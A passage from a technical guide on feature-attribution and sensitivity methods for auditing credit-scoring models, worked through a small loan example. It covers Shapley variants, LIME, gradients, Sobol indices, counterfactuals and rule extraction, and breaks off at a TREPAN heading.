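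*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the disagreement as one about indirect influence, meaning whether a feature that cannot change the output by itself should count as an input. For a refusal letter it should not, because Regulation B requires the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and a conditional chart could put "new customer" among them. The interventional version is therefore the better basis for claiming that certain inputs moved a score and that the reasons in a letter are true.

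The conditional version can help an auditor who suspects that a model uses a stand-in for a protected attribute. When Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model of mortality, body mass index still received credit because it was correlated with the remaining features. If a protected attribute left out of a lender's model received such credit, that would be a reason to investigate the model, but it does not replace a comparison of refusal rates by group.

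The conditional version also needs an estimate of how the features vary together, which the model does not contain. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe *shapr*, a software package with many ways to make this estimate, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pre-trained models to make it. Each method adds a second model for the auditor to check. Jullum and colleagues also report that almost all other packages compute only the interventional version, so a chart labelled "SHAP" is probably interventional even if the accompanying text defines it differently.

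### KernelSHAP: estimating from a sample of feature sets

An exact Shapley calculation needs v for every set of features. Three features form 8 sets, but 20 features form 1,048,576, and each set requires a model run for every reference row. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, reduces the work by treating the problem as a regression.

The software draws a sample of feature sets. For each one it keeps the applicant's values for the features in the set, fills in the others from the reference rows, and averages the resulting scores. It then fits a sum with one number per feature to these averages. A set of s features has the weight

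(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one has a weight of 0.1 and a set of five about 0.0014, so the very small and very large sets count most. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the full set, which forces the fit to match the starting score and the applicant's score exactly. With every set included, the fitted numbers are the Shapley values.

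Aas and colleagues distinguish two approximations in KernelSHAP. The first is sampling the feature sets, which introduces an error that varies between runs and shrinks as the sample grows. The second is filling in the unknown features as if they were independent. This is a choice of value function, and more sampling does not change it, so a provider that reports a converged KernelSHAP result has addressed only the sampling error.

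The sampling scheme affects how many model runs are needed to reach a given precision. According to Jullum and colleagues, drawing each feature set together with its complement and correcting the weights can match the standard method's accuracy with 5% to 50% as many sets.

The fitted sum should not be used as a small scoring model. With all-zero reference data, it starts at 0.10 and adds 0.40 for each problem, so it gives 0.50 to an applicant whose only problem is low income, but her real score is 0.30. Since 0.50 is the refusal threshold, anyone who used the explanation to predict decisions would expect the lender to refuse people it approves.

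### TreeSHAP's two modes

Many credit models are ensembles that add up the outputs of decision trees. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values exactly and quickly, without sampling feature sets. It can do this with either of two value functions, so readers can't tell which one the provider used if a report gives only the method's name.

In interventional mode, the software fills in unknown features from a reference dataset, as described above. Path-dependent mode uses counts of training cases instead. When a tree splits on a known feature, the calculation follows the applicant's branch. When the tree splits on an unknown feature, the calculation follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way.

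This can make the result depend on the order of the splits. Suppose 40% of the training cases have both low income and high debt, 40% have neither, 10% have only low income, and 10% have only high debt. One tree that reproduces the loan formula splits on income first and then on debt. If only income is known, the calculation follows the low-income branch, where 80% of cases have high debt, and gives 0.78. If only debt is known, it averages the two income branches with equal weight and gives 0.60. The resulting attributions are 0.31 for low income and 0.13 for high debt.

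A tree that splits on debt first gives each applicant the same score as the other tree, but the two features' shares are swapped. The interventional and conditional versions would both give each feature 0.22 for either tree.

Path-dependent mode is therefore a poor substitute for the conditional version, although its designers intended it to account for dependence between features. Jullum and colleagues describe it as often severely biased in practice. It also assigns zero to any feature on which no tree splits, so it would not reveal that another feature is standing in for that one, as conditional values can. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) recommends interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data, accompanied by a discussion of conditional values where features are structurally linked. An auditor should ask which mode and software version were used,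 and should not accept "exact" as an answer, since both modes calculate exact values, but of different quantities.

### LIME: a straight-line fit near the case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near one case. The software makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It gives copies closer to the original more weight, then fits a linear model to the weighted outputs. The slopes of that model are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

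L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where L is the weighted squared error, π holds the distance weights, and Ω is a penalty that keeps g simple.

How the copies differ from the original depends on the type of data. For text, LIME deletes words. For images, it replaces patches of pixels with an average of neighbouring pixels. For tables, a common choice is to draw new values at random around the originals. These replacements serve the same purpose as reference data, and the analyst has to choose them too.

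In the loan example, there is one copy for each of the four combinations of income and debt. With equal weights and no penalty, the fitted slopes for low income and high debt are both 0.40. If each changed feature halves a copy's weight, both slopes rise to 0.467. As the weight of the farthest copy, which has neither low income nor high debt, approaches zero, both slopes approach 0.60.

None of these lines fits every point. With equal weights, the line predicts 0.80 for the applicant, whose real score is 0.90, because LIME does not enforce the sum rule. With no weight on the farthest point, the line matches her score exactly but predicts −0.30 for a person with neither problem, whose real score is 0.10.

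Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's usual weights as heuristic and show that only the KernelSHAP weights recover Shapley values. An earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), found that the difference between the two sets of weights significantly affects how much credit features get for non-linear effects. This is a good reason to report the weights, but it does not show that LIME's are wrong. For a customer who wants to know what would happen if she changed one thing, 0.60 is the more useful figure, since removing either problem alone lowers her score by that much.

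Shapley values and LIME also compare a prediction with different averages. In an example from Aas and colleagues, a model predicts whether a driver will crash. Shapley values explain the gap between the driver's risk and the average over all drivers, while LIME's values explain the gap between that risk and the average over similar drivers. A provider that switches methods therefore changes the comparison group, so differences between the two charts do not by themselves indicate an error in either.

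### Gradients and integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a faster approach, because software can compute their gradients directly. The same approach works on the loan formula if low income (I) and high debt (D) can take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient for income is then 0.20 + 0.40 D, and the gradient for debt is 0.20 + 0.40 I. For the refused applicant, I and D are both 1, so both gradients equal 0.60.

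These gradients are rates of change at a single point and need not add up to the score. Here they sum to 1.20, which is more than the score. A gradient can also be close to zero for an input that matters a great deal. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the curve has flattened by x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. A heatmap of plain gradients would show this input as almost irrelevant.

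Integrated gradients avoid the problem by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The line from an all-zero baseline to the refused applicant runs through the points where low income and high debt both equal α, as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for each feature is 0.20 + 0.40 α, which averages 0.40 over the line. Each feature therefore gets 0.40, and the total matches the score difference of 0.80.

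The baseline matters as much here as it does for Shapley values. If the baseline is a person with low income only, income gets 0 and debt gets 0.60. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) repeated an integrated-gradients analysis with a different baseline and got different attributions from the same network. It concluded that neither set of attributions was wrong, and that an "important" variable may simply be the one whose value is furthest from the baseline.

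Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the loan example with a zero baseline, but not in general. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a function that cubes the sum of two inputs. For inputs of 5 and 1 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients attribute 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while Shapley values attribute 170 and 46. Both pairs sum to 216, but they divide it differently because integrated gradients increase both inputs together, whereas a Shapley calculation switches them on one at a time.

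Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. If it evaluates the gradient at the end of each step, two steps give 0.50 for each loan feature and ten steps give 0.42, while the exact value is 0.40. If the attributions don't add up to the score difference, as the sum rule requires, there were too few steps.

Gradient methods do not work on tree ensembles, whose outputs jump from one value to another. For the same reason, they cannot explain the lender's final yes-or-no decision, whose gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. A gradient-based explanation therefore always concerns a score.

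### Running the model on inputs that cannot occur

Most of these methods run the model on cases the software has made up. Mixing an applicant's values with those of a reference row can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. *RelShap* (2026) warns that filling in features from training rows may create unrealistic combinations, which makes it unclear what the replacement means.

The loan example shows how much can depend on such cases. Suppose again that every new customer has low income and nobody else does. A second model uses N in place of I:

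f₂ = 0.10 + 0.20 N + 0.20 D + 0.40 (N × D).

The second model gives every applicant in the lender's data the same score as the original. Yet the interventional Shapley value is 0.25 for income under the original model and 0.25 for new customer under the second. The difference comes entirely from combinations of feature values that are absent from the data, such as an existing customer with low income. Conditional Shapley values are the same for both models.

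El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. Their paper concerns models that look for attacks in network traffic, where some inputs are impossible by definition. For example, the mean packet length cannot exceed the maximum, and a connection that does not use TCP cannot have TCP flags. If two models agree on every input that obeys such rules, a method that queries only those inputs and uses the same random draws for both models must give them the same explanation. This guarantee no longer holds if a query that breaks the rules can affect the result.

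They then compared standard LIME with a version that repairs its altered copies to obey the rules, on four datasets and three types of model. In six of the twelve combinations, standard LIME picked the same top features on every run, an overlap of 1.0. With the repairs, the overlap in those six fell to between 0.39 and 0.86, with a mean of 0.575. A measure of how well LIME's rankings matched the models' behaviour changed sign in five of the twelve combinations.

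The experiment shows that a perfect repeatability figure can depend on how LIME makes its copies. It does not establish that impossible inputs caused the difference, because the new version changed the sampling as well as adding the repair. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how often standard LIME broke the rules, and their paper omits some settings needed to repeat the experiment exactly. Lower repeatability is also not evidence that the repaired explanations are more accurate.

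An audit benefits from separating impossible inputs from those that have not appeared in the data yet. Mean packet length can never exceed maximum packet length, so an explanation loses nothing by avoiding inputs where it does. But an existing customer with low income could apply tomorrow, and the two loan models would treat her differently, so that combination is worth testing even though the data contain no such person. Providers should list the combinations they exclude and give the reason for each. The auditor should also know which made-up inputs the method used, because a provider with a reason to mislead can build a model that behaves differently on them than on real ones.

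### The settings an auditor needs

Whichever method the provider used, the auditor needs to know the exact model version and which of its outputs the attributions are for. For example, with all-zero reference data, income and debt each get 0.40 when the output is the loan score but 0.50 when it is the decision (0 for approval, 1 for refusal). Many credit models also produce log odds, and a contribution to log odds can't be read as percentage points. The provider should say how it grouped or encoded features, and whether the chart shows signed values, absolute values or values rescaled to add up to 100%.

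The other settings depend on the method.

| Method | Settings that change the question | Settings that change the precision | Income and debt in the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values in general | Reference data; interventional or conditional value function; for conditional, the columns included and the way of estimating dependence | Number of feature orders or sets, if not all | 0.40 and 0.40 from zero; 0.25 and 0.25 from the evenly split group; 0.042 and 0.522 where 90% have low income and 10% high debt |
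| KernelSHAP | The same, plus any clustering or averaging of reference rows | Number of feature sets, sampling scheme, random seed | As above, with sampling error when there are many features |
| TreeSHAP | Interventional or path-dependent mode; reference rows for the first, training counts and tree structure for the second | None for the feature sets, which the calculation covers exactly | 0.22 and 0.22, or 0.31 and 0.13, on the correlated training data |
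| LIME | How it makes altered copies; distance measure and weights; penalty and number of features kept | Number of copies, random seed | From 0.40 and 0.40 to 0.60 and 0.60 |
| Gradient | The point at which the software takes it; any multiplication by the input | Any smoothing | 0.60 and 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline and path | Number and placement of steps | 0.40 and 0.40 from zero; 0 and 0.60 from low income only |

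A description can look complete but lack details needed to reproduce the results. Sarpong and Commey give an example entry for a credit-risk explanation that specifies interventional TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference samples from the training data. An auditor can understand the comparison from this entry, but needs to know which 1,000 rows were used to get the same numbers.

If a provider no longer knows which reference data it used, the sum rule allows a partial check, because subtracting all the Shapley values from the applicant's score gives the starting score. With a score of 0.90 and Shapley values of 0.042 and 0.522, the starting score is 0.336. This rules out an all-zero reference, which would give 0.10, but it doesn't identify the reference group. A group in which 10% have low income and 90% have high debt also has an average score of 0.336, yet using it reverses the ranking of the two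 features.

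## Sensitivity analysis and counterfactuals: changing inputs and watching the output

Sensitivity analysis measures only how the output changes when inputs change. Unlike Shapley values, it therefore needs no rule for dividing the 0.40 that low income and high debt add only when both are present. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the analysis, but the result depends on the starting values, how far the analyst moves each input, and whether the other inputs change at the same time.

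Most of these methods come from engineering and environmental science, where people needed to understand large computer simulations. In *Position Paper*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue that explaining a machine learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that machine learning researchers have partly reinvented the older field's methods without crediting it.

### One input at a time

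In the simplest analysis, the analyst starts from a base case and changes one input at a time, recording the new output and restoring the input before changing the next. Starting from an applicant with none of the three features, the analyst finds that low income and high debt each raise the score by 0.20. Adding both effects to the starting score of 0.10 gives 0.50, but the model's score for an applicant with both features is 0.90, because the two features interact to add another 0.40 that this method misses.

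This analysis covers four of the eight kinds of applicant, all of whom the lender approves. If the analyst starts from the refused applicant instead, removing either problem lowers the score by 0.60, which is three times the effect found from the first base case. The method and model are the same in both analyses, so a one-at-a-time result means little without its base case.

Changing one input at a time leaves a rapidly growing share of the possible input combinations untested as the number of inputs increases. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture the possible inputs as a cube with the base case at its centre. Moving one input at a time never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. With three inputs, the sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten it fills only 0.25%. The untested combinations don't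 matter if the model is linear, because each input then has the same effect everywhere. In a review of 280 highly cited papers, Saltelli and colleagues found that 34% used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, while fewer than one in ten had a clearly linear model.

One-at-a-time changes are still the right evidence for a claim about one applicant. For claims about the whole model, the Morris method repeats the changes from many starting points. In the loan example, the effect of low income would be 0.20 from some starting points and 0.60 from others, which shows the interaction. Scholbeck and colleagues describe a common routine in which analysts use a method like this, which needs little computation, to find the inputs that matter before running a more thorough method that needs more.

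### Average curves and individual curves

A partial dependence plot shows the average output as one input changes. The analyst gives every case in a dataset the same value for that input, leaves the other inputs alone, runs the model and averages the outputs, then repeats this for other values:

PDⱼ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, other inputs of case i).

Suppose half of the applicants have low income, half have high debt, and the two are unrelated. The average score is 0.20 if nobody has low income and 0.60 if everybody does.

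That average rise of 0.40 applies to no actual applicant. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves show one line per case instead of the average. The line rises by 0.20 for people with modest debt, from 0.10 to 0.30, and by 0.60 for people with high debt, from 0.30 to 0.90. Averaging can even hide an effect completely. If a feature raised the scores of half the applicants and lowered those of the other half by the same amount, its partial dependence plot would be flat. A flat plot is therefore weak evidence that a feature had no effect, and an auditor should ask for the individual curves.

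Correlated inputs cause a different problem, because both kinds of plot combine input values that rarely or never occur together. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, describes these plots as most appropriate for independent inputs. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) simulated 200 cases with two nearly equal inputs and an outcome equal to the first input plus the square of the second. He then fitted a decision tree with 100 end points to these cases. At low values of the first input, the partial dependence curve was far above the true effect, because it averaged in the tree's outputs for input combinations that didn't occur in any of the cases.

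The curve accurately showed the tree's outputs. But a validator who used such a curve to judge whether a model had learned a sensible relationship could reject a good model because of outputs that no applicant will ever receive.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as an alternative that stays close to the data. The analyst divides an input's range into intervals and, in each one, takes only the cases whose value falls there. The software moves each of these cases from the lower edge of the interval to the upper edge, keeps its other inputs, and averages the changes in output. Adding up the averages from left to right gives the curve:

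ALEⱼ(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, other inputs of case i) − f(zₖ₋₁, other inputs of case i) ] − constant.

The first sum runs over the intervals up to x, the second over the nₖ cases in interval k, and zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the interval's edges. The constant centres the curve on zero.

The loan formula illustrates the difference if low income and high debt are each spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are nearly equal for every applicant. Averaging the scores of applicants at each income level gives a curve that climbs from 0.10 to 0.90, because it includes the effect of their debts. Partial dependence gives a straight line from 0.20 to 0.60, partly based on applicants with very low income and no debt, who don't exist in this population. The ALE curve also rises by 0.40, but by 0.15 over the first half of the range and 0.25 over the second.

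For any fixed level of debt, the score rises in a straight line as the income problem gets worse. The ALE curve steepens because income problems and debt are correlated, so the people further along it also have more debt. The curve therefore summarises the effect of small changes for the people found at each point, and would mislead an applicant who used it to predict her own score after a large fall in income.

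ALE takes little compute because it needs only two model runs per case, regardless of the number of intervals. A partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 25 times as many. Comparing the two curves is also a useful check. According to *Model Interpretation* (2018), if they agree even though the inputs are correlated, the input's effect is probably additive and unrealistic combinations have had little effect on the partial dependence plot. If they are far apart, the input interacts with a correlated one, the model is extrapolating, or both.

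### Shuffling a column

Written as a formula, permutation importance is the growth in average error after the analyst shuffles column j:

importance of j = average L(y, f(case with j shuffled)) − average L(y, f(case)),

where y is the target and L is the penalty for missing it, often the squared difference. If the target is the loan model's own original score, the second average is zero. In the evenly split population, shuffling income changes its value for half of the applicants, and their scores move by 0.20 or 0.60. The average squared change is 0.10 for income, 0.10 for debt and zero for being a new customer.

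Providers usually measure error against real outcomes, such as whether each borrower repaid, so an attribute can have an importance of zero and still affect the scores. For example, a model might add 0.20 to the risk score of every new customer, although new customers repay as reliably as everyone else and do not differ in income or debt. Shuffling the new-customer column would not change the average error, so its importance would be zero, even though some new customers would be refused loans because of the added 0.20. A provider that claims an attribute played no part should measure how much shuffling it changes the scores rather than the errors.

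Correlation between inputs can also distort the ranking. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise, with a correlation of 0.9 between two of the inputs. In random forests and neural networks, these two ranked above three other inputs with the same weight, and frequently above one with a larger weight. The order stayed correct in a linear model. Shuffling one of two correlated inputs creates cases unlike any in the training data, and flexible models can give erratic outputs for those cases.

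In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with restricted shuffling, which gives each case only values that are plausible given its other inputs. Under this definition, the correct importance of each correlated input falls to 0.033, from 0.167 when all inputs are independent, because most of what one input contributes can be inferred from the other. With free shuffling, the correlated inputs still scored roughly 0.167 in the linear model and the neural network, and higher in the random forest.

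Restricted shuffling measures what an input contributes beyond the others, while free shuffling measures how strongly the model responds to that input. In the lender example, all new customers have low income and no existing customers do. Because customer status determines income, restricted shuffling cannot change anyone's income and gives it zero importance, even if the model refuses only people with low income. Free shuffling is therefore the safer test of a claim that an attribute played no part.

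Different restricted methods also give different results. In a regression of Boston house prices, Borgonovo and colleagues found that the importance of a zoning variable fell from about 220 under free shuffling to 0.72 under one restricted method and 54 under another. An auditor who sees a "conditional permutation importance" score in a file therefore needs to know which method produced it.

### Sobol indices

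Variance-based analysis changes all the inputs together and divides the variance of the output among them. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, are the standard way to report the result. If the inputs are independent, the variance of the output Y splits into one part for each input, one for each pair, and so on:

Var(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₖ.

Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, a guide to a software package, define the main indices as follows:

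- First-order index: Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)
- Interaction index: Sᵢⱼ = ( Var( E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] ) − Vᵢ − Vⱼ ) / Var(Y)
- Total index: Tᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

The first-order index of an input is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst could fix that input. The total index adds the share due to every interaction that involves the input.

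In the evenly split population, the four scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.90 have a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.09. The average score is 0.20 without low income and 0.60 with it. These two averages have a variance of 0.04, so income has a first-order index of 0.04/0.09, or 0.444, and so does debt. The remaining variance of 0.01 comes from the interaction between income and debt, which has an index of 0.111. Income and debt therefore each have a total index of 0.556, while being a new customer has a first-order and total index of zero. The total indices add up to more than 1 because those for income and debt both include the interaction.

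These figures are for the score. If the decision is coded as 0 for approval and 1 for refusal, income, debt and their interaction each account for a third of its variance. The interaction matters more for the decision than for the score because no one is refused for income or debt alone. Both sets of indices describe a population and cannot explain why a particular applicant was refused.

#### When the inputs are correlated

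The division of variance is unique only if the inputs are independent. Suppose instead that 40% of applicants have both problems, 40% have neither, and 10% have each problem alone. The first-order indices of income and debt both rise to 0.762, and their total indices fall to 0.238. First-order effects can now add up to more than the whole variance, and total effects to less (*On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis*, 2021). The indices no longer represent percentages of variance explained (*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, 2026). With independent inputs, a first-order index never exceeds the total index, so if a report shows one that does, by more than sampling error, the model's inputs are correlated.

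An input that the model does not use can also get a high first-order index. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) considers the same copying model as Janzing and colleagues, which does not use its second input. If both inputs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the unused input has a first-order index of 0.81 and a total index of zero.

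Shapley effects apply Shapley's averaging to shares of variance, so the percentages add up to 100 again. Income and debt each get 0.50 in the correlated population. But the input that the copying model ignores gets 0.405, so using Shapley effects to describe what a model does is open to the same objection as using conditional Shapley values. Another option is to treat correlated inputs as one group, which gives a valid share for the group but not for its individual members.

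#### What the estimates cost

For most models the analyst has to estimate the indices by sampling. The usual design starts with two independent random tables, A and B, with N cases each. For each input, the software makes a copy of A and replaces that input's column with the one from B. The total index then comes from the squared changes in output between A and the copy:

Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ [ f(A) − f(A with column i from B) ]² / Var(Y).

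Comparing the copy with B gives the first-order index. With p inputs, computing the whole set of indices takes N(p + 2) model runs (Vannucci, 2026, *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*). If N is 1,000, that means 5,000 runs for the three loan inputs and 102,000 for a model with 100 inputs. A complete decomposition, including all interactions, has 1,023 terms for ten inputs, so analysts often report only the first-order and total indices.

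A bank can easily run a scoring model 102,000 times, but an outside assessor who pays per query may not be able to. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends Sobol indices when the analyst can run the model at least enough times to build an accurate emulator, a fast approximation of the model. Iooss and Prieur built emulators of a three-input test function from 50, 100 and 200 runs, which scored 0.78, 0.88 and 0.98 on a measure of predictive accuracy where 1 is perfect. The sensitivity estimates were satisfactory with the most accurate emulator but quickly lost precision as emulator accuracy fell. A provider that uses an emulator should therefore report the emulator's accuracy.

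Vannucci estimates first-order indices by fitting a model to existing records alone. An assessor who has only past applications and their scores could try this. However, the method assumes that inputs are independent, which is rarely true of loan applicants' data.

### Counterfactual explanations

The methods so far start with a change and measure the response. A counterfactual explanation starts with the response the customer wants and searches for the smallest change that would produce it. For the loan model, the search is for a case x′ that

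minimises distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0.50.

If distance is measured by the number of inputs changed, the refused applicant has two equally near counterfactuals. Removing either problem lowers her score to 0.30. Someone at the lender may choose which one she reads about, or it may depend on the order in which the software tries the inputs. This leaves the provider some freedom to pick the more convenient reason.

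*Explaining decisions made with AI* (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2019), draft guidance for UK organisations, recommends documenting why some types of explanation take priority and making the other relevant types available. The same practice would suit tied counterfactuals. The letter could give both, or give one chosen by a written rule and offer the other on request.

#### Distance

Real inputs have units, and which change is nearest can depend on the units chosen. Suppose low income means less than €2,000 a month and high debt means more than €10,000, and the applicant earns €1,800 and owes €13,000. In euros, the income change is nearer, because she needs €200 more income or €3,000 less debt. But monthly incomes vary much less than debts. If a typical spread among applicants is €800 for income and €15,000 for debt, the changes are 0.25 and 0.20 of a spread, so the debt change is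 nearer. Neither measure accounts for which change would be easier for her to make.

An auditor can confirm that a counterfactual changes the decision by running the model once, but must search to confirm that no smaller change would also do so. If the model has 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are 4,525 ways to change up to three of them, so the auditor can try them all. An auditor can't try every change to many continuous inputs, so "the smallest change" can only mean the smallest one the software found.

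#### Feasibility

The nearest counterfactual may require a change that the applicant cannot make, such as becoming younger, or can make only by waiting, such as gaining years of employment. A provider can exclude such changes from the search, but it should list the exclusions, because if age is the only input that would reverse a decision, excluding it hides the decision's dependence on age.

Inputs also change together. An applicant who takes a better-paid job may start at zero months with her new employer, and one who repays a debt from savings has less saved. If the model uses those inputs too, a counterfactual that changes only income or only debt could wrongly show that the applicant would be approved. The provider should run the model with all the changes she would experience.

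#### Changing the score and changing the risk

A counterfactual describes how the model behaves, and the model may rely on features that indicate risk without causing it. If the applicant moved €4,000 of her debt into her partner's name, her recorded debt would fall below the limit and her score would drop from 0.90 to 0.30, but the household would owe as much as before and might be just as likely to miss payments. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that a predictive model alone cannot show whether a feature causes a change in the real outcome. Showing this requires further assumptions about causes, even if the model predicts perfectly.

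The letter can therefore truthfully say that the lender would have approved her if her debt had been modest. It should not say that reducing her recorded debt would make her a safer borrower unless the lender has separate evidence, such as a study of what happened to borrowers who repaid debts.

### Ranges, distributions and step sizes

A sensitivity result is hard to interpret without a record of the input changes that produced it, because step size alone can determine whether the output changes. If a decision tree splits on income at €2,000, raising income from €1,800 by €100 has no effect on the output, while raising it by €300 may change the output sharply.

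| Method | What the provider should record |
|---|---|
| One at a time | Base case; lowest and highest value of each input; step size |
| Partial dependence and individual curves | Cases included; values tried; groups drawn separately; correlations with other inputs |
| Accumulated local effects | Interval edges; number of cases in each interval |
| Permutation importance | Target (real outcomes or the model's scores); error measure; dataset; free or restricted shuffling; number of shuffles and random seed |
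| Sobol indices | Distribution of each input and any dependence between inputs; score or decision; sampling design and N; any emulator and its accuracy |
| Counterfactuals | Distance and scaling; inputs the search could change, with their limits and step sizes; stopping rule; all solutions found; rule for choosing among them |

The record also needs a source for every range, because limits taken from last year's applicants mean something different from limits an analyst thought reasonable.

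### Sensitivity auditing

A complete record can still contain a badly chosen range. Suppose a provider calculates the loan model's Sobol indices for a population in which 1% of applicants have high debt, instead of half. The first-order index of debt falls from 0.444 to 0.128, and that of income rises to 0.840. The calculation is correct but misleading if half of the lender's applicants have high debt. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may adjust the uncertainty in their inputs until the results look acceptable. Sensitivity auditing includes a check for inflated or deflated ranges.

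*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) set out this procedure for models that feed into public policy, where the parties to a dispute have an interest in how certain the evidence looks. *Discussion Paper* (2017) says it covers the entire modelling process, including motivation, power relations and hidden assumptions. Its seven-point checklist includes looking for tacit assumptions, finding the sensitive ones before critics do, and keeping the analysis on the question the model is supposed to answer. The 2012 paper also tells auditors to watch for mathematics used as rhetoric. An index reported to three decimals would be an example if the distributions behind it were guesses.

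Many of the lender's important assumptions are not inputs to the model, so no Sobol index covers them. One is the threshold. In the evenly split population, any threshold above 0.30 and up to 0.90 refuses the same quarter of applicants, but a threshold of exactly 0.30 refuses three quarters. Another is the outcome the model predicts, since a single late payment and a complete default are different events. The auditor would ask who made these choices, what alternatives they considered and who is harmed by a mistake. A lender that loses more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one has reason to prefer a low threshold. Refusing a reliable borrower causes harm that may not appear in the lender's accounts.

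Banks already do part of this work, because the model risk guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed require them to document a model's theory, assumptions and limitations. Sensitivity auditing also examines the interests behind the assumptions and involves outsiders. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* recommends letting the people concerned use their own knowledge to scrutinise the modelling. For instance, a debt advice charity could tell a lender whether its definition of low income makes sense for people with seasonal work.

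The procedure has no pass mark, and auditors may disagree about which assumptions to examine. *Discussion Paper* acknowledges that not every rule applies to every model. Findings about motives are also harder to prove than a change in a score. An auditor can limit this weakness by testing each doubt with a rerun where possible, such as counting refusals under a different threshold, and by reporting separately the doubts that no rerun can settle.

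## Rule extraction: replacing the model with rules a person can read

Rule extraction produces a few if-then rules or a small decision tree that a reader can use to reach a decision for any applicant without running the model. This makes it broader than a counterfactual, which covers one applicant, or a sensitivity index, which covers one input. A provider can offer the rules as evidence of how its model decides in general, but the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the rules match the model. A poor match can go unnoticed when it is reported as a single percentage.

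### Agreement rate, precision, coverage and rule length

Suppose 60% of the lender's applicants have neither low income nor high debt, 15% have only high debt, 5% have only low income, and 20% have both. The model refuses only those with both. The provider gives the auditor the rule "refuse if income is low".

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which a rule and the model give the same decision. This rule agrees with the model in 95% of cases and differs only on applicants with low income and modest debt. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that approves every applicant would agree with the model in 80% of cases. Agreement is also different from accuracy, which compares decisions with real outcomes such as repayment.

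Coverage is the share of cases that meet a rule's conditions. Precision is the share of those cases in which the model gives the decision stated in the rule. The low-income rule, which predicts refusal, covers 25% of applicants. Its precision is 80%, because the model refuses four in five of those applicants and approves the rest. Rule length is the number of conditions, a rough measure of how easy a rule is to read.

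| Rule | Agreement rate | Coverage | Precision | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuse | 80% | none | none | 0 |
| Refuse if low income | 95% | 25% | 80% | 1 |
| Refuse if high debt | 85% | 35% | 57% | 1 |
| Refuse if either | 80% | 40% | 50% | 2 |
| Refuse if both | 100% | 20% | 100% | 2 |

Refusing anyone with either problem agrees with the model exactly as often as refusing nobody, although the two policies treat 40% of applicants differently.

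For scores rather than decisions, *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (ICO), suggests R², the share of the variation in the original model's output that the simpler model reproduces. A tree with a single question about income would predict a score of 0.78 for everyone with low income and 0.14 for everyone else. Its R² is 0.80, but it would predict 0.78 for an applicant with low income and modest debt whose score from the original model is 0.30.

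### Reading the network or querying it

Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the late 1980s. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, classified the methods partly by how much of the network's internal structure they use. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, kept that division in their review of 89 papers.

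Decompositional methods extract rules from a network's internal units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result. The analyst treats each unit as either on or off, finds the conditions that switch it on, and chains these conditions together. Suppose a small network reproduces the lender's decisions with one hidden unit, which adds I and D and switches on when the total exceeds 1.5. Only applicants with both problems switch it on, and the network refuses whenever it is on, so the extracted rule is "refuse if both". Rules are rarely this easy to extract from modern networks. According to *NN2Rules* (2022), earlier decompositional methods assumed a single hidden layer.

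Pedagogical methods run the network on many cases and learn rules from its outputs. They don't use the network's internals, so they work on any type of model. Eclectic methods examine individual units but produce rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

### TREPAN: growing a tree from queries

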